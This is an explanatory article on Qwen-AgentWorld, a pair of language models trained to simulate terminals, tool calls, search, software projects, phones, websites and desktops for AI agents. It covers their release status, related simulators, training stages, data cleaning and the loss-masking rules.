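# Qwen-AgentWorld: language models trained to simulate the environments AI agents work in

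## What the Qwen team released and why

Qwen-AgentWorld is a pair of language models that predict how software will respond when an AI agent uses it. Given a command for a terminal or a tap on a phone screen, they write the text that the real terminal or phone would probably return. They come from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, which is better known for its general-purpose Qwen models. The team published a paper on 23 June 2026 and announced the models on X the next day. The business news outlet 第一财经 (2026) reported in *千问发布原生语言世界模型Qwen-AgentWorld* that the team released AgentWorldBench with the models. This test set pairs each prediction task with what a real environment returned. The larger model scored slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on it.

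### The two models, and what anyone can download

The models' full names are Qwen-AgentWorld-35B-A3B and Qwen-AgentWorld-397B-A17B. The first number in each name is the count of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. According to its model card, the smaller model has 35 billion parameters in total, and the "A3B" in its name means that 3 billion of them are active.

The two figures differ because the models use a mixture of experts. Each layer holds 256 small sub-networks, called experts. For each token (a word or a fragment of one), the layer runs eight selected experts, plus one that always runs. The total parameter count therefore determines how much memory the model takes up, while the active count roughly determines the computation per token. In the larger model's name, "397B-A17B" means 397 billion parameters with 17 billion active on each pass, as SemiAnalysis explains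 for the general Qwen model of the same size. The larger model needs about eleven times the memory of the smaller one but only about six times the computation per token.

Only the smaller model is open to everyone. Alibaba released its weights (the file of parameter values) and AgentWorldBench, according to a release-day article by the technology news site 智东西, *开源！阿里甩出首个语言世界模型，能造智能体环境* (2026). Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, according to SourcePulse's *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a summary of the team's code repository. The hosting company Featherless lists the same licence on its page for the model, *Qwen/Qwen-AgentWorld-35B-A3B* (2026). The repository also contains the team's instructions for simulating and scoring each kind of environment.

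The Qwen team does not seem to have released the 397B weights. In September 2026, the cloud provider Vultr described only the 35B model on its Qwen-AgentWorld page, and there is no sign of a later release. The 397B model is easy to confuse with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which Alibaba released openly in February. That model is the same size but has no world-model training, and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* introduces it as a general vision-language model.

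Outside groups cannot repeat the team's experiments on tool-using agents with the same simulator, because those experiments used the unreleased 397B model. The more than 10 million recorded interactions used in training do not appear among the open files either. Outsiders can still run the smaller model on the benchmark, using commands Qwen provides to generate predictions, have GPT-5.2 score them and add up the results.

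### Agents, policies and world models

In this field, an agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps. For example, someone might ask an agent to move Thursday's dentist appointment to Friday. The agent can't see the calendar at first, so its first action is to request Thursday's events. The calendar program returns a list with the dentist at 3 p.m., and that list is the observation. The agent then requests Friday's events. Those fill the whole afternoon, so it tries to move the appointment to 10 a.m. The program may confirm the change, or it may return an error because the agent has permission to read the calendar but not to edit it, and the agent has to try something else. Actions and observations alternate until the agent finishes or gives up, and the record of one run is called a trajectory.

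The policy is the part of the agent that chooses the next action, based on what has happened so far. A world model takes the same history plus that action and predicts the resulting observation. In the calendar case, a policy would produce the request for Friday's events and a world model would produce the list of them. Since requests and lists are both text, a language model can learn to write either.

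In the calendar example, the world model can't predict everything from the history. Once the agent has moved the dentist appointment to Friday at 10 a.m., the history is enough to work out that any later listing of Friday must include it, but not what else is on the calendar that day. For that, the world model needs a written description of the starting state, or it has to make up something plausible. The Qwen team ran into the same problem at scale when training agents in simulation. Agents gained less from the training when the simulator had too little detail about the starting state.

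The Qwen team trained its world models in three stages, much the same as those used to train a chatbot. First, in pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Then, in supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples that pair an input with a good output. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring system rates them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

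Chain-of-thought reasoning is text in which a model works through a problem before giving its answer. Qwen-AgentWorld produces it before each predicted observation. A judge model is a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. The team needed one because a predicted page of search results can be good without matching the real page word for word.

Qwen calls the result a "native" world model, meaning that the models learned to predict environments during pretraining rather than as a late addition. In its announcement, Qwen said this was the objective "from day one", which is a little generous. The 35B model started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, which had already been through general pretraining. The team then added a further round, called continual pretraining, with environment records in the mix. On the model card, Qwen more precisely describes environment modelling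 as the objective from continual pretraining onward.

### Seven kinds of environment, all as text

The models simulate seven kinds of environment, which the team calls domains. Four are already text-based, and the other three are screens that a person would normally look at and click.

| Domain | Example of an action | Example of an observation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (MCP) | Query an office database for equipment marked "expired" or "to be returned" | The matching records, with serial numbers, status and vendor |
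| Search | Extract US presidential election results from a Wikipedia page | A table covering 60 elections |
| Terminal | Type the command that compiles a program written in C | The compiler's messages, including its warnings |
| Software engineering | Run a project's tests after editing one of its files | A report of which tests passed and which failed |
| Android | Tap the delete icon in an app's toolbar | The next screen, such as a request for confirmation |
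| Web | Click "View Details" on a list of jobs | The full job posting, with its requirements |
| Desktop operating system | Choose File, then Print, in a spreadsheet program | The print settings and a preview of the document |

MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way to connect language models to outside programs such as databases, calendars and note-taking apps. Each program comes with a list of its tools and the format for requests, so the world model has to read a new set of rules for nearly every task in this domain. In software engineering, the available tools also vary from one code project to the next. In a terminal, the set of operations stays fixed, but the state of the machine varies, including which files exist, which programs are installed and what earlier commands have changed.

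For the three screen domains, the models read and write structured text instead of pixels. 智东西 lists the formats as accessibility trees, HTML and the markup that describes an app's layout. An accessibility tree is a nested list of what is on a screen, used by screen-reading software for blind users. For example, a window may contain a toolbar, which contains a button labeled "Delete". When the agent taps that button, the world model writes the tree it predicts for the next screen. A browser can render HTML predictions as images, which is how the team made its illustrations of simulated screens.

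Qwen noted in an update to the model card that the download contains only language weights, although the model's inherited architecture has places for visual components. One popular serving program fails on startup unless users set an option to skip the missing parts.

Working in text lets a single model simulate a phone, a website and a shell session, but it omits some of what a person would see. A photograph or a chart that exists only as an image may appear in the tree only as a label, and the tree doesn't reliably show whether one window covers another. The team lists combining screenshots with text as future work.

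### Why simulate software that already exists

All of these environments already exist, and a real terminal's output is always correct. According to the team's blog post, as relayed by 智东西, the team simulates them to make general agents more capable, not to cut costs or replace the real environments. Interaction with real environments remains the "gold standard" for making sure that an agent behaves reliably. The team presents simulation as a complement with two advantages, scale and control.

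An agent in reinforcement learning has to attempt thousands of tasks, and each task needs an environment set up with the right accounts, files and applications. Engineers can write programs to generate some of these environments. This works well for a self-contained code project but badly for a search engine, whose behaviour depends on the contents of the web. A language world model can simulate an environment from a written description alone. In one experiment, the team created about 4,000 simulated environments by varying a small pool of recorded runs on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles email, scheduling and files. The world model had not been trained on OpenClaw.

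A simulator lets the trainer control how the environment behaves. A real online service may fail too rarely for an agent to learn how to respond. The trainer can instruct a simulator to return occasional errors, or to complete only half of a batch of requests, so that the agent practices recovering. The team also had the model simulate fictional worlds, such as a 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars, with matching news articles and population records. An agent cannot answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to learn to search.

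The same freedom carries a risk, because the simulator can also produce errors by mistake. An agent might then learn habits that work in the simulator and fail elsewhere. I think this is the practical meaning of the "gold standard" remark. The team tested its simulation-trained agents on benchmarks outside the simulator.

The team's disclaimer about cost is easy to believe for a terminal, where a real command costs almost nothing and the simulator has to reason before every reply. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens of output for most queries. The disclaimer is harder to believe for live search, because commercial search services usually charge for each query. The team still considers cost in its plans for future work, which include a router that would choose between the simulator and the real environment by weighing cost against fidelity.

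Qwen made bolder claims in its announcement on X than in the blog post. It wrote that reinforcement learning in a controlled simulation "surpasses training in real environments", a claim that rests on one comparison, in web search. Qwen also wrote that "nobody has trained" language models to model environments, which is wrong as stated. Several of the same researchers had published WebWorld, a world model for websites, in February 2026, and the team's own paper discusses many other such models. In the model card, Qwen makes the narrower, more defensible claim that this is the first language world model to cover these seven domains in a single model.

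The team studied two uses of Qwen-AgentWorld. In the first, it simulates the environment for a separate agent model. The agent acts, Qwen-AgentWorld predicts the resulting observation, and reinforcement learning improves the agent while the simulator stays unchanged. The predictions have to be good enough for the agent to learn from.

In the second use, the team trained a model to predict observations and then used the same model as an agent, on the theory that practice in predicting the results of actions would help it choose actions better. The predictions don't have to be good enough to replace a real environment, as long as the practice improves the model's choices. To test whether it does, the team ran the model on seven agent benchmarks after the prediction training, with no agent training in between. Three of the benchmarks were in areas that the prediction training had left out.

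## What a language world model is and how it differs from other simulators

Both uses depend on the same prediction task. The Qwen team defines a language world model as a text generator that writes the next observation, given a description of the environment and everything that has happened in it so far. In symbols, it learns the probability distribution

p(oₜ₊₁ | c, o₁ … oₜ, a₁ … aₜ)

where c is the system prompt (the text that sets up the simulation), each o is an observation, each a is an action, and t is the number of the current turn. The vertical bar means "given". For every text that the environment might return next, the expression gives a probability that depends on the prompt and the whole history, including the action the agent has just taken. In training, the correct answer is whatever the real environment returned at that point.

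A language model generates one token at a time, so the probability of an observation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model normally samples each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same history can lead to different observations. Different reasoning before the prediction can also change the observation.

The formula has no term for success because Qwen-AgentWorld predicts only the observation. A trainer who uses the model as a simulator therefore needs some other way to score the agent. The world model in *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of the closest predecessors, also predicted a reward with each observation, which was 1 if the agent had completed the task and 0 otherwise.

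### The system prompt and the full disk

The system prompt has five parts, which the Qwen team illustrates with a terminal. The task description is an instruction to act as a terminal and predict the exact output of each command. The action space lists what the agent can send: keystrokes with a waiting time, including the key combinations that interrupt a program. The initial state describes the machine before the agent acts, with Ubuntu 22.04, Python 3.10.12, 16 GB of memory, and a 64 GB disk with 41 GB free. The demonstrations are sample actions with their outputs, such as downloading a code project and then waiting three seconds for the progress messages. The simulation instruction specifies how the model should behave in this particular run.

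For a terminal, only the initial state and the control instruction change from run to run. For tool calls and software engineering, the action space changes too.

The control instruction in the example limits the machine to 2 GB of free disk space. When the agent installs PyTorch, a large machine-learning library, the download must reach 100%, and the installation must then fail during unpacking with the error "No space left on device". After that, `df -h`, which reports disk use, must show the temporary folder `/tmp` as 100% full, and `pip cache list` must show the downloaded package file.

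The failure has many consequences beyond those stated in the instruction. Importing PyTorch in Python must produce an error saying that no such module exists, because the installation never finished. A second attempt to install it must also fail, unless the agent has freed some space. Saving a new file in `/tmp` must fail, but listing the files there must still work, since that writes nothing to the disk. If the agent deletes a large file from `/tmp`, the next `df -h` must show that disk usage has dropped by roughly the size of that file. The model has to work out each of these results from the text of the earlier turns.

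The control instruction in the example also conflicts with the initial state. The initial state lists 41 GB free, but the instruction allows only 2 GB, so the model has to follow the instruction from the first command onward. The instruction also departs from how the real software works. In the version of pip that the prompt specifies, `pip cache list` shows only packages that pip built on the machine, not ones it downloaded. A control instruction can therefore make the simulator less faithful as well as more useful, and an agent could learn something false about pip from this one.

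### State that exists only as text

A real machine doesn't need the history. It holds a complete state, s, which includes every file, running process and setting. An action changes that state and produces an observation:

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

This notation, from *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), means that the new state and the observation both come from the current state and the action. The observation may reveal little of the change. For example, deleting a file in a terminal usually prints nothing, but the file must be missing from every later listing. The language world model doesn't have s, so it has to reconstruct the relevant part of the state from the prompt and the earlier turns.

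Sometimes the earlier text contains enough information for the model to predict the environment's response exactly. In one of the Qwen team's examples, the agent displays a short file and several turns later asks for its size in bytes. In its reasoning, the model counts the file letter by letter, including the invisible line breaks, and gets the correct answer of 53.

At other times the model has to invent the answer, as with the unknown events in the calendar example. Suppose the agent opens a settings file that neither the prompt nor the history has mentioned. The simulator might invent contents that set a web server to port 8080. From then on, the server has to answer on 8080, a search of the folder for "8080" has to find that file, and the file's size has to match the invented text. On a real machine, all of this would have been fixed before the agent opened the file.

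Li and colleagues describe the same problem in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. The game engine stores what is inside a closed drawer, but the text the agent receives doesn't include it. They therefore gave the world model a fuller description of the starting state than the agent gets. Without such a description, the drawer has no fixed contents until someone opens it, and it may hold a spoon in one run and a candle in the next. In reinforcement learning, where an agent attempts the same task many times, two attempts could then differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the agent.

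The model can't determine some facts that are fixed in reality. For example, a Python program that sets its random-number generator to a given starting value produces the same "random" numbers every time, but the model can't calculate them without running the program. In one case the Qwen team examined, the model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't do this, and its output had the right format but not the right values.

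Simulating a search engine is different from simulating a terminal. The team calls search stateless because a query doesn't change the web. Everything the agent has done is visible in the conversation, so the simulator mainly needs to know what the web contains. It still has to be consistent, since a page the agent opens should match the snippet that led there. A terminal is stateful because each command can change what later commands return, so the simulator has to follow cause and effect over many turns. Although search is stateless, every model the team tested got its lowest score on it.

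To test how well models keep track of state, the Qwen team wrote programs to check predictions that depend on a change made in an earlier turn, such as reading a file that the agent had written. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld passed 78.0% of these checks for tool calls but only 51.2% for the terminal. The best of the other models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 56.1% for the terminal. The team chose only turns that depend on earlier ones, which are harder than average. In *GlobeBench* (2026), an outside test, Qwen-AgentWorld passed 15 of 32 items on carrying side effects forward, slightly more than the median for 18 general-purpose models, but it solved only 14.5% of the items in the whole test.

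Long simulations are also difficult because a simulator's early mistakes stay in the history it reads. When an agent works inside the simulator, that history consists of the simulator's own predictions, whereas tests on recorded runs use the real history. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a lack of correction matters. They had current models predict how small rule-governed worlds would develop, and scored the predicted changes from 0 to 1. With full rules but no feedback, scores fell from 0.68 to 0.44 as the models predicted further ahead. With only loose descriptions of the rules, they fell from 0.27 to 0.04. When the models had the same loose descriptions but acted in the world and saw the true state after each action, scores fell only from 0.43 to 0.39.

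A simulator used for training has an easier job in one respect, because the files it invents only have to be consistent, not match hidden originals. The decline in accuracy over many turns can also be much milder. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), ordinary language models that simulated nine text environments passed 96.1% of state checks in the first five turns and 89.4% after turn 25.

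### Other kinds of simulator

Researchers also use "world model" for several other systems. Dreamer and Genie 3 predict images, or compressed versions of them. Agent World Model, introduced in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is a method for producing ordinary programs that act as environments, and is unrelated to Qwen-AgentWorld. *CWM* (Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) describes a language model trained to predict what each line of a program does when it runs.

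| System | Does the same action always give the same result? | What it can simulate | How a trainer can score the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, Genie 3 | No guarantee | Games, robots, visual scenes | Dreamer learns to predict the reward; Genie 3 needs a separate scorer |
| Agent World Model | Yes, if the database starts out the same | Applications that someone can write as a program | Code compares the database before and after |
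| CWM | No guarantee, but running the real program settles the answer | Python programs and code projects | Run the project's tests |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | No guarantee | Any environment that works through text | A judge model, or an answer fixed in advance |

Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, compresses what the agent sees into a list of numbers and predicts how each action will change them. The agent can then practise inside those predictions. The list carries over between steps as a running state, but people can't read or edit it in plain language. Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, generates a visual world from a text prompt and responds to the user's movements in real time, at 24 frames per second. According to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, it stays consistent for minutes, and users can change events with further prompts. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* introduces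 a successor that relies on Gemini models to help keep the simulation coherent. Visual simulators like these can show what a room looks like from the other side, which text does poorly, but they are a bad fit for an agent that needs the exact wording of an error message.

Agent World Model avoids the hidden-state problem by storing the state in a database. For each of 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop, GPT-5 wrote a set of tasks, a database with sample records, the tools for using it, and code to check the result. An average environment has 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code, and generating one cost about 57 cents. If an agent cancels an order, the program updates the order's record in the database and every later query reads the updated version, so no model has to keep track of the cancellation.

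Wang, Xu and colleagues compared training in these environments with training that used GPT-5 as the simulator, keeping the tasks and tools the same. On BFCLv3, a benchmark of how well models call tools, their 8-billion-parameter agent scored 53.8 before training, 65.9 after training in the coded environments and 52.5 after training with GPT-5. The gap was much smaller for a 14-billion-parameter agent, which scored 70.2 with the coded environments and 67.7 with GPT-5. This is good evidence for using coded environments over a general model prompted to simulate them. It is weaker evidence against Qwen-AgentWorld, because GPT-5 was not specially trained as a world model and the Qwen team did not compare its own simulator with coded environments.

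Code has drawbacks too. The researchers had two models check 100 of the environments for bugs. One found bugs in 74% of them and judged that bugs made 14.0% of tasks impossible, while the other's figures were 83% and 11.5%. The 8-billion-parameter agent scored 60.0 on BFCLv3 when code alone decided the reward by inspecting a database, compared with 65.9 when a judge model also read the agent's actions. The method also doesn't cover web browsing or information search. The Qwen team makes the opposite trade, describing its approach as giving up determinism for generality.

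CWM is closer to Qwen-AgentWorld because it is a language model that predicts observations as text. Meta's team recorded more than 120 million Python functions as they ran. In these records, the action is a line of code and the observation is the value of each local variable afterwards. If the line is `x = x + 1` and x was 4, the model has to write that x is now 5. This training data is unusually exact because the Python interpreter supplies the right answer at every line. However, the records leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files on disk, which are much of what a terminal simulator has to track.

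Meta also trained CWM on 3 million trajectories, which it collected by having agents fix bugs in real code projects. The actions were commands and edits, and the observations were the machine's responses. CWM learned to predict both. Meta's aim was a better programming model, though, not a simulator for training other agents.

### From text games to the open web

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Wang, Todd and colleagues ran one of the first careful measurements of language models in this role. In 31 text games about everyday science and common sense, they asked GPT-4 to predict the game's state after an action. GPT-4 received the complete previous state, including every object and its properties, so it didn't have to guess at anything hidden.

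GPT-4 still made many mistakes. The researchers separated the direct effect of an action, such as a tap turning on, from what the environment then does by itself, such as water filling a cup in the sink. On steps where something changed, GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of the direct effects and 49.7% of the changes that followed on their own. Its best result for both together was 59.9%. Most of its errors involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge.

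Wang and colleagues pointed out that at 59.9% accuracy per step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is below 1%. This slightly understates GPT-4's chances, since many actions in a game change nothing, and its best score on those steps was 73.9%. But even at 73.9% per step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is only about 5%. These figures are out of date, since they describe a 2024 model with no training for the task.

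Li and colleagues showed how much such training helps by fine-tuning two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tens of thousands of recorded runs per environment. The scores below are for the Qwen model and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples in its prompt. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning |
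|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0.0% | 48.9% |

The two near-perfect scores come from the two environments in which the world model received a full description of the starting state. This is consistent with the hidden-state problem, although the environments also differ in other ways. Exact match is too strict a measure where several wordings would be acceptable, as in TextWorld. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) also points out that a high text-matching score does not guarantee that an agent would make the same decision after reading the prediction as it would after reading the environment's real response.

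Li and colleagues therefore added a more practical test. They let an agent solve a task inside the world model, then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means that planning in the simulator worked as well as acting in the real environment. The ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where the simulator had to make up search results. TextWorld's high ratio suggests that many of its inexact predictions did no harm.

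*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, February 2026), also from the Qwen team, applied essentially the same formula as Qwen-AgentWorld to the open web, with web pages as the observations. The researchers trained models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 1.06 million trajectories. Some came from programs that clicked at random, some from agents that set their own goals on a site, and some from agents with assigned tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 1,000 examples that included reasoning before the prediction. The resulting models could simulate sessions of more than 30 steps.

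Xiao and colleagues also used WebWorld to generate 8,000 trajectories for training agents. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on such trajectories improved by 9.2% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. In another experiment, an agent used WebWorld to preview the results of possible actions before choosing one, and WebWorld did better than GPT-5 at providing these previews. The WebWorld models also showed some ability to simulate code, graphical interfaces and games.

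### Was Qwen-AgentWorld the first?

In the paper's abstract, the Qwen team calls its models the first language world models to simulate seven domains through long chain-of-thought reasoning. That description holds up as a whole, since none of the earlier systems in the paper's long survey of related work covers the same range in one model. WebWorld came closest in method, but its training data was mostly web pages, and its performance in other domains relied on transfer from that data.

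The count of seven domains depends partly on how the environments are divided. A terminal and a software project overlap considerably, and in the Android, web and desktop domains the model's task is to predict a structured description of the next screen. Still, a model that can simulate both a phone and a database covers a wider range of environments than its predecessors did.

Each part of Qwen-AgentWorld's approach had been tried before. WebWorld reasoned before predicting, and Xiao and colleagues list two earlier trained models that also did, WMA and DreamGym. RLVR-World had used reinforcement learning to train a world model, covering text, web and video. Other groups had already trained agents against simulated tools and search engines.

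The word "native" is the weakest part of the claim. The Qwen team contrasts its approach with fine-tuning a general-purpose model, but its own environment training also came after general pretraining. Meta's team had done much the same with CWM nine months earlier, adding its 3 million agent trajectories in a middle stage of training, before any fine-tuning. The Qwen team used a much wider range of environments at this stage than Meta did.

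## How the models learned to predict observations

The Qwen team trained on more than 10 million trajectories from three sources. It ran agents on machines it set up for the purpose, gathered other groups' public interaction records, and reused runs by agents inside the company. It used the public records only for continual pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used only in-house runs, and the team spent most of its data-cleaning effort on those. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own outputs, so a small flaw in the data can grow as training continues.

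Qwen's model card states that no outputs from external API services (services that other programs can use through an interface) entered the training pipeline. Qwen probably means other companies' language models, whose terms of use often forbid customers to train rival models on their outputs. Taken literally, the statement would also exclude results from live search engines and online calendars, which the models learned to imitate. Outsiders can't check the claim because the trajectories aren't public. The team did use agent runs by Claude Opus 4.6 in a later experiment, but only to help train a separate agent.

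### From a recorded run to a training example

In a normal agent record, the language model writes the actions and the environment replies. The team's training format reverses these roles, so the actions arrive as the user's messages and the model has to write the environment's replies.

A trajectory can supply one exercise per turn. In the dentist example, the agent listed Thursday's events, listed Friday's, and then tried to move the appointment. One exercise gives the model only the system prompt and the request for Thursday's events, and the correct answer is Thursday's list. Another gives it both lists and the attempt to move the appointment, and the correct answer might be an error about missing permission. In continual pretraining, the model learned from every turn of a trajectory. For the later stages, the team picked one turn at random from each trajectory to make the exercises more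 varied. The team had also found that reinforcement learning collapsed when it used several exercises from the same trajectory, because they share most of their text.

In the dentist example, the model can't tell from the earlier turns that the agent lacks permission to edit the calendar. A model trained on many such cases learns to guess. The team reduced the guessing by adding information to the system prompt. For each search trajectory, it used the recording to write an instruction containing the question the agent was trying to answer, the correct answer, and an order not to reveal that answer. For terminals and other environments that depend heavily on their starting state, it added instructions about the output to some of the examples. These instructions also taught the model to obey control instructions in general, which the team relied on later when it trained agents in simulation.

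The team threw out trajectories with fewer than two turns, as well as tool-call and software runs in which the agent used a tool that the prompt didn't list. It also dropped phone, website and desktop recordings spoiled by HTTP errors, missing state files or CAPTCHAs. It then removed turns without actions, which came from pauses or someone narrating a demonstration.

Agents often get stuck in a loop in which they send garbled input, receive an error and try again. The team skipped these exchanges but carried the current state forward, so that the next valid turn still had the right history. Simply deleting them would have broken the chain of states that later turns depend on.

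Screen recordings have a different problem. When a phone responds slowly, the recorder may capture the old screen again after a tap, as if the tap had done nothing. A model trained on many such examples learns to copy the previous screen regardless of the action, so the team removed turns in which the screen hadn't effectively changed.

This cleaning makes the data tidier than real software, where websites do return HTTP errors and tapping a greyed-out button does nothing. The team says that unchanged screens typically come from slow responses, but the filter, as described, would also remove turns in which the agent tapped a disabled button. A simulator trained on the remaining turns may predict changes too often.

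### Continual pretraining on real replies

In continual pretraining, the model learned to write observations directly, without reasoning first. Training used the standard objective for language models. The model assigns a probability p to each token of the real observation, and training reduces the loss, −log p. The loss is 0.69 if p is 50% and 6.9 if p is 0.1%.

The team added texts on industrial control and manufacturing, cybersecurity, law, medicine, finance, current affairs and general encyclopedic topics to the trajectories. A recording of a hospital's software can teach a model how a patient record is laid out, but to fill in a new record plausibly, the model also has to know which drugs doctors prescribe for which illness. Because the added texts don't show an agent interacting with an environment, the team used them as single-turn examples, with the same training objective as the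 trajectories.

The team says this wider knowledge helps the model simulate specialised environments outside its seven domains. That is plausible, but the team does not seem to have trained a version without the added texts, so the effect of those texts is unknown.

Training an ordinary agent to predict observations is usually a mistake. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models after pretraining, gives the standard rule that the loss should cover only what the agent wrote, meaning its reasoning, tool calls and final answer. If the loss also covers tool results and web pages, the agent may learn to make up a tool's reply instead of calling the tool. The loss still falls smoothly, so engineers get no warning.

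A world model is supposed to make up the tool's reply, so the Qwen team did the opposite of what the guide recommends. The guide's warning still matters for the team's second use of the technique, where the same model also works as an agent. The reversed conversation format may offer some protection, because the model is trained to write observations only in conversations where the user's messages contain actions.

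### Leaving repetitive replies out of the loss

Many tool replies teach a model almost nothing. For example, some agents have a "think" tool that returns the note it was given, and other tools repeat the settings they just received. The team found that such turns added noise to training, but it couldn't delete them because later turns depend on them. Instead, it kept them in the text the model reads and left most of their tokens out of the loss, a technique called loss masking.

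A program decides which turns to mask by comparing the words of the action with the words of the observation. It ignores capital letters and counts each different word once. If A is the set of words in the action and O the set in the observation, the program calculates four statistics:

- Overlap, |A ∩ O| / |A|, is the share of the action's words that reappear in the observation.
- Novelty, |O \ A| / |O|, is the share of the observation's words that weren't in the action.
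- Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ O| / |A ∪ O|, is the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two texts together.
- The length ratio is the number of characters in the observation divided by the number in the action.

The program then puts each turn into one of seven classes.

| Class | Rule | Typical case | Share of tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Novelty at least 60%, length ratio above 1 | Reading a file | 100% |
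| Expansion | Overlap and novelty at least 50%, length ratio above 1.5 | Fetching a web page with its metadata | 100% |
| Action | Novelty at least 50%, and a length ratio of at most 1 or a short reply | Sending an email and getting "sent" | 100% |
| Transform | Novelty below 50%, length ratio below 1 | A long input that returns a status word | 50% |
| Boilerplate | Overlap at least 50%, novelty below 50% | A service that repeats the request | 10% |
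| Echo | Overlap at least 70%, novelty below 30% | The "think" tool | 5% |
| Other | Everything else | None given | 100% |

Suppose an agent uses the "think" tool to write "check the config file". The action's words are *think*, *check*, *the*, *config* and *file*. The observation has the same words, except that *thought* replaces *think*. Four of the action's five words reappear, so the overlap is 80%. One of the observation's five words is new, so the novelty is 20%. The turn is an echo, and 5% of its tokens count towards the loss.

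The agent then reads the file. The action's words are *read*, *config* and *file*. The file contains 40 different words, including *config* and *file*. The other 38 are new, so the novelty is 95%, and the observation is much longer than the action. The turn is a retrieval, and all of its tokens count.

A turn can fit more than one class, so the order in which the program checks them matters. The "think" turn also meets the looser conditions for boilerplate, so the program arrives at 5% only if it tests for echoes first. None of the published rules uses Jaccard similarity, which is 67% for that turn. The rules ignore tool names, so they work on tools the team has never seen.

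However, word counts only roughly measure how much a model can learn from a reply. If a calendar program repeats a long request and adds only "permission denied", the turn looks like mere repetition, even though those two words are what the agent most needs to know. Conversely, random identifiers make a turn look more novel because they are new every time, but no model can predict them.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) deals with random identifiers by changing the loss from −log p to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. With −log p, the loss is ten times as large at a probability of 0.1% as at 50%. With 1 − p, it is only twice as large, so training puts less pressure on the model to predict unpredictable tokens. The method also stops training on tokens that the model already predicts confidently.

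*ECHO* (2026) offers some independent support for masking repetitive text. It describes terminal agents that learn to predict the terminal's output while they learn to act. Its training leaves out standard warnings about badly formatted tool calls, because the model memorises them within about 60 training steps. File names, test failures and byte counts remained informative throughout. But memorised text produces almost no loss anyway, so it isn't clear how much masking helps. The Qwen team does not seem to have published a comparison with and without masking.

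Qwen's program evaluates each turn as a whole, whereas *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects parts of each observation. The method splits an observation into sentences or blocks of a web page and gives the agent's model one piece at a time in place of the full observation. It then measures how probable each piece makes the agent's actual next response. If one sentence in a search result makes that response much more likely than the other sentences do, the model is trained to predict that sentence and not the rest of the result.

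In tests on question answering and online shopping, this selective method improved on reinforcement learning alone, whereas predicting whole observations sometimes did worse than reinforcement learning alone. But Ran and colleagues were trying to improve agents rather than build simulators. A simulator has to write the whole page, so its training has to include the parts that the agent will ignore.

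Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, question whether a model should learn to predict tool replies at all. Search results depend on changing websites and secret ranking rules, and test results depend on files and programs that the model can't see. They argue that predicting such details is of little use to an agent that can call the tool instead, and they cite Qwen-AgentWorld as an example of the approach they reject. Their own model, also based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, predicts whether a proposed action will help with the task and rewrites the action if it won't. With this model, agents' average scores on six benchmarks were 3.2 to 6.7 points higher than with the strongest alternative they tried.

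This objection is reasonable when the real tool is available, but much weaker when the model replaces the tool, because the model's job is then to predict the tool's replies. Even an agent with real tools might learn something from practicing these predictions, and the Qwen team tested that separately.

### Teaching the model to reason first

After continual pretraining, the model could write plausible observations, but it had not been trained to write out its reasoning first. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to identify what the action is meant to do, recall the relevant state, and decide what form the observation should take before making each prediction. According to the team, this reasoning reduces invented details and keeps long simulations more consistent.

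The recordings contain no reasoning of this kind, since a terminal only prints its output, so the team had a general-purpose reasoning model write it. The model attempted the prediction three times for each of 10,250 queries. A separate judge model scored the attempts and compared them in pairs to find the best. The team discarded a query if its best attempt fell below a minimum score. This procedure, known as rejection sampling, left 7,094 examples.

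| Domain | Queries | Examples kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (MCP) | 261 | 179 | 68.6% |
| Search | 1,466 | 1,042 | 71.1% |
| Terminal | 1,826 | 1,580 | 86.5% |
| Software engineering | 402 | 249 | 61.9% |
| Android | 1,975 | 1,337 | 67.7% |
| Web | 2,697 | 1,605 | 59.5% |
| Desktop operating system | 1,623 | 1,102 | 67.9% |
| Total | 10,250 | 7,094 | 69.2% |

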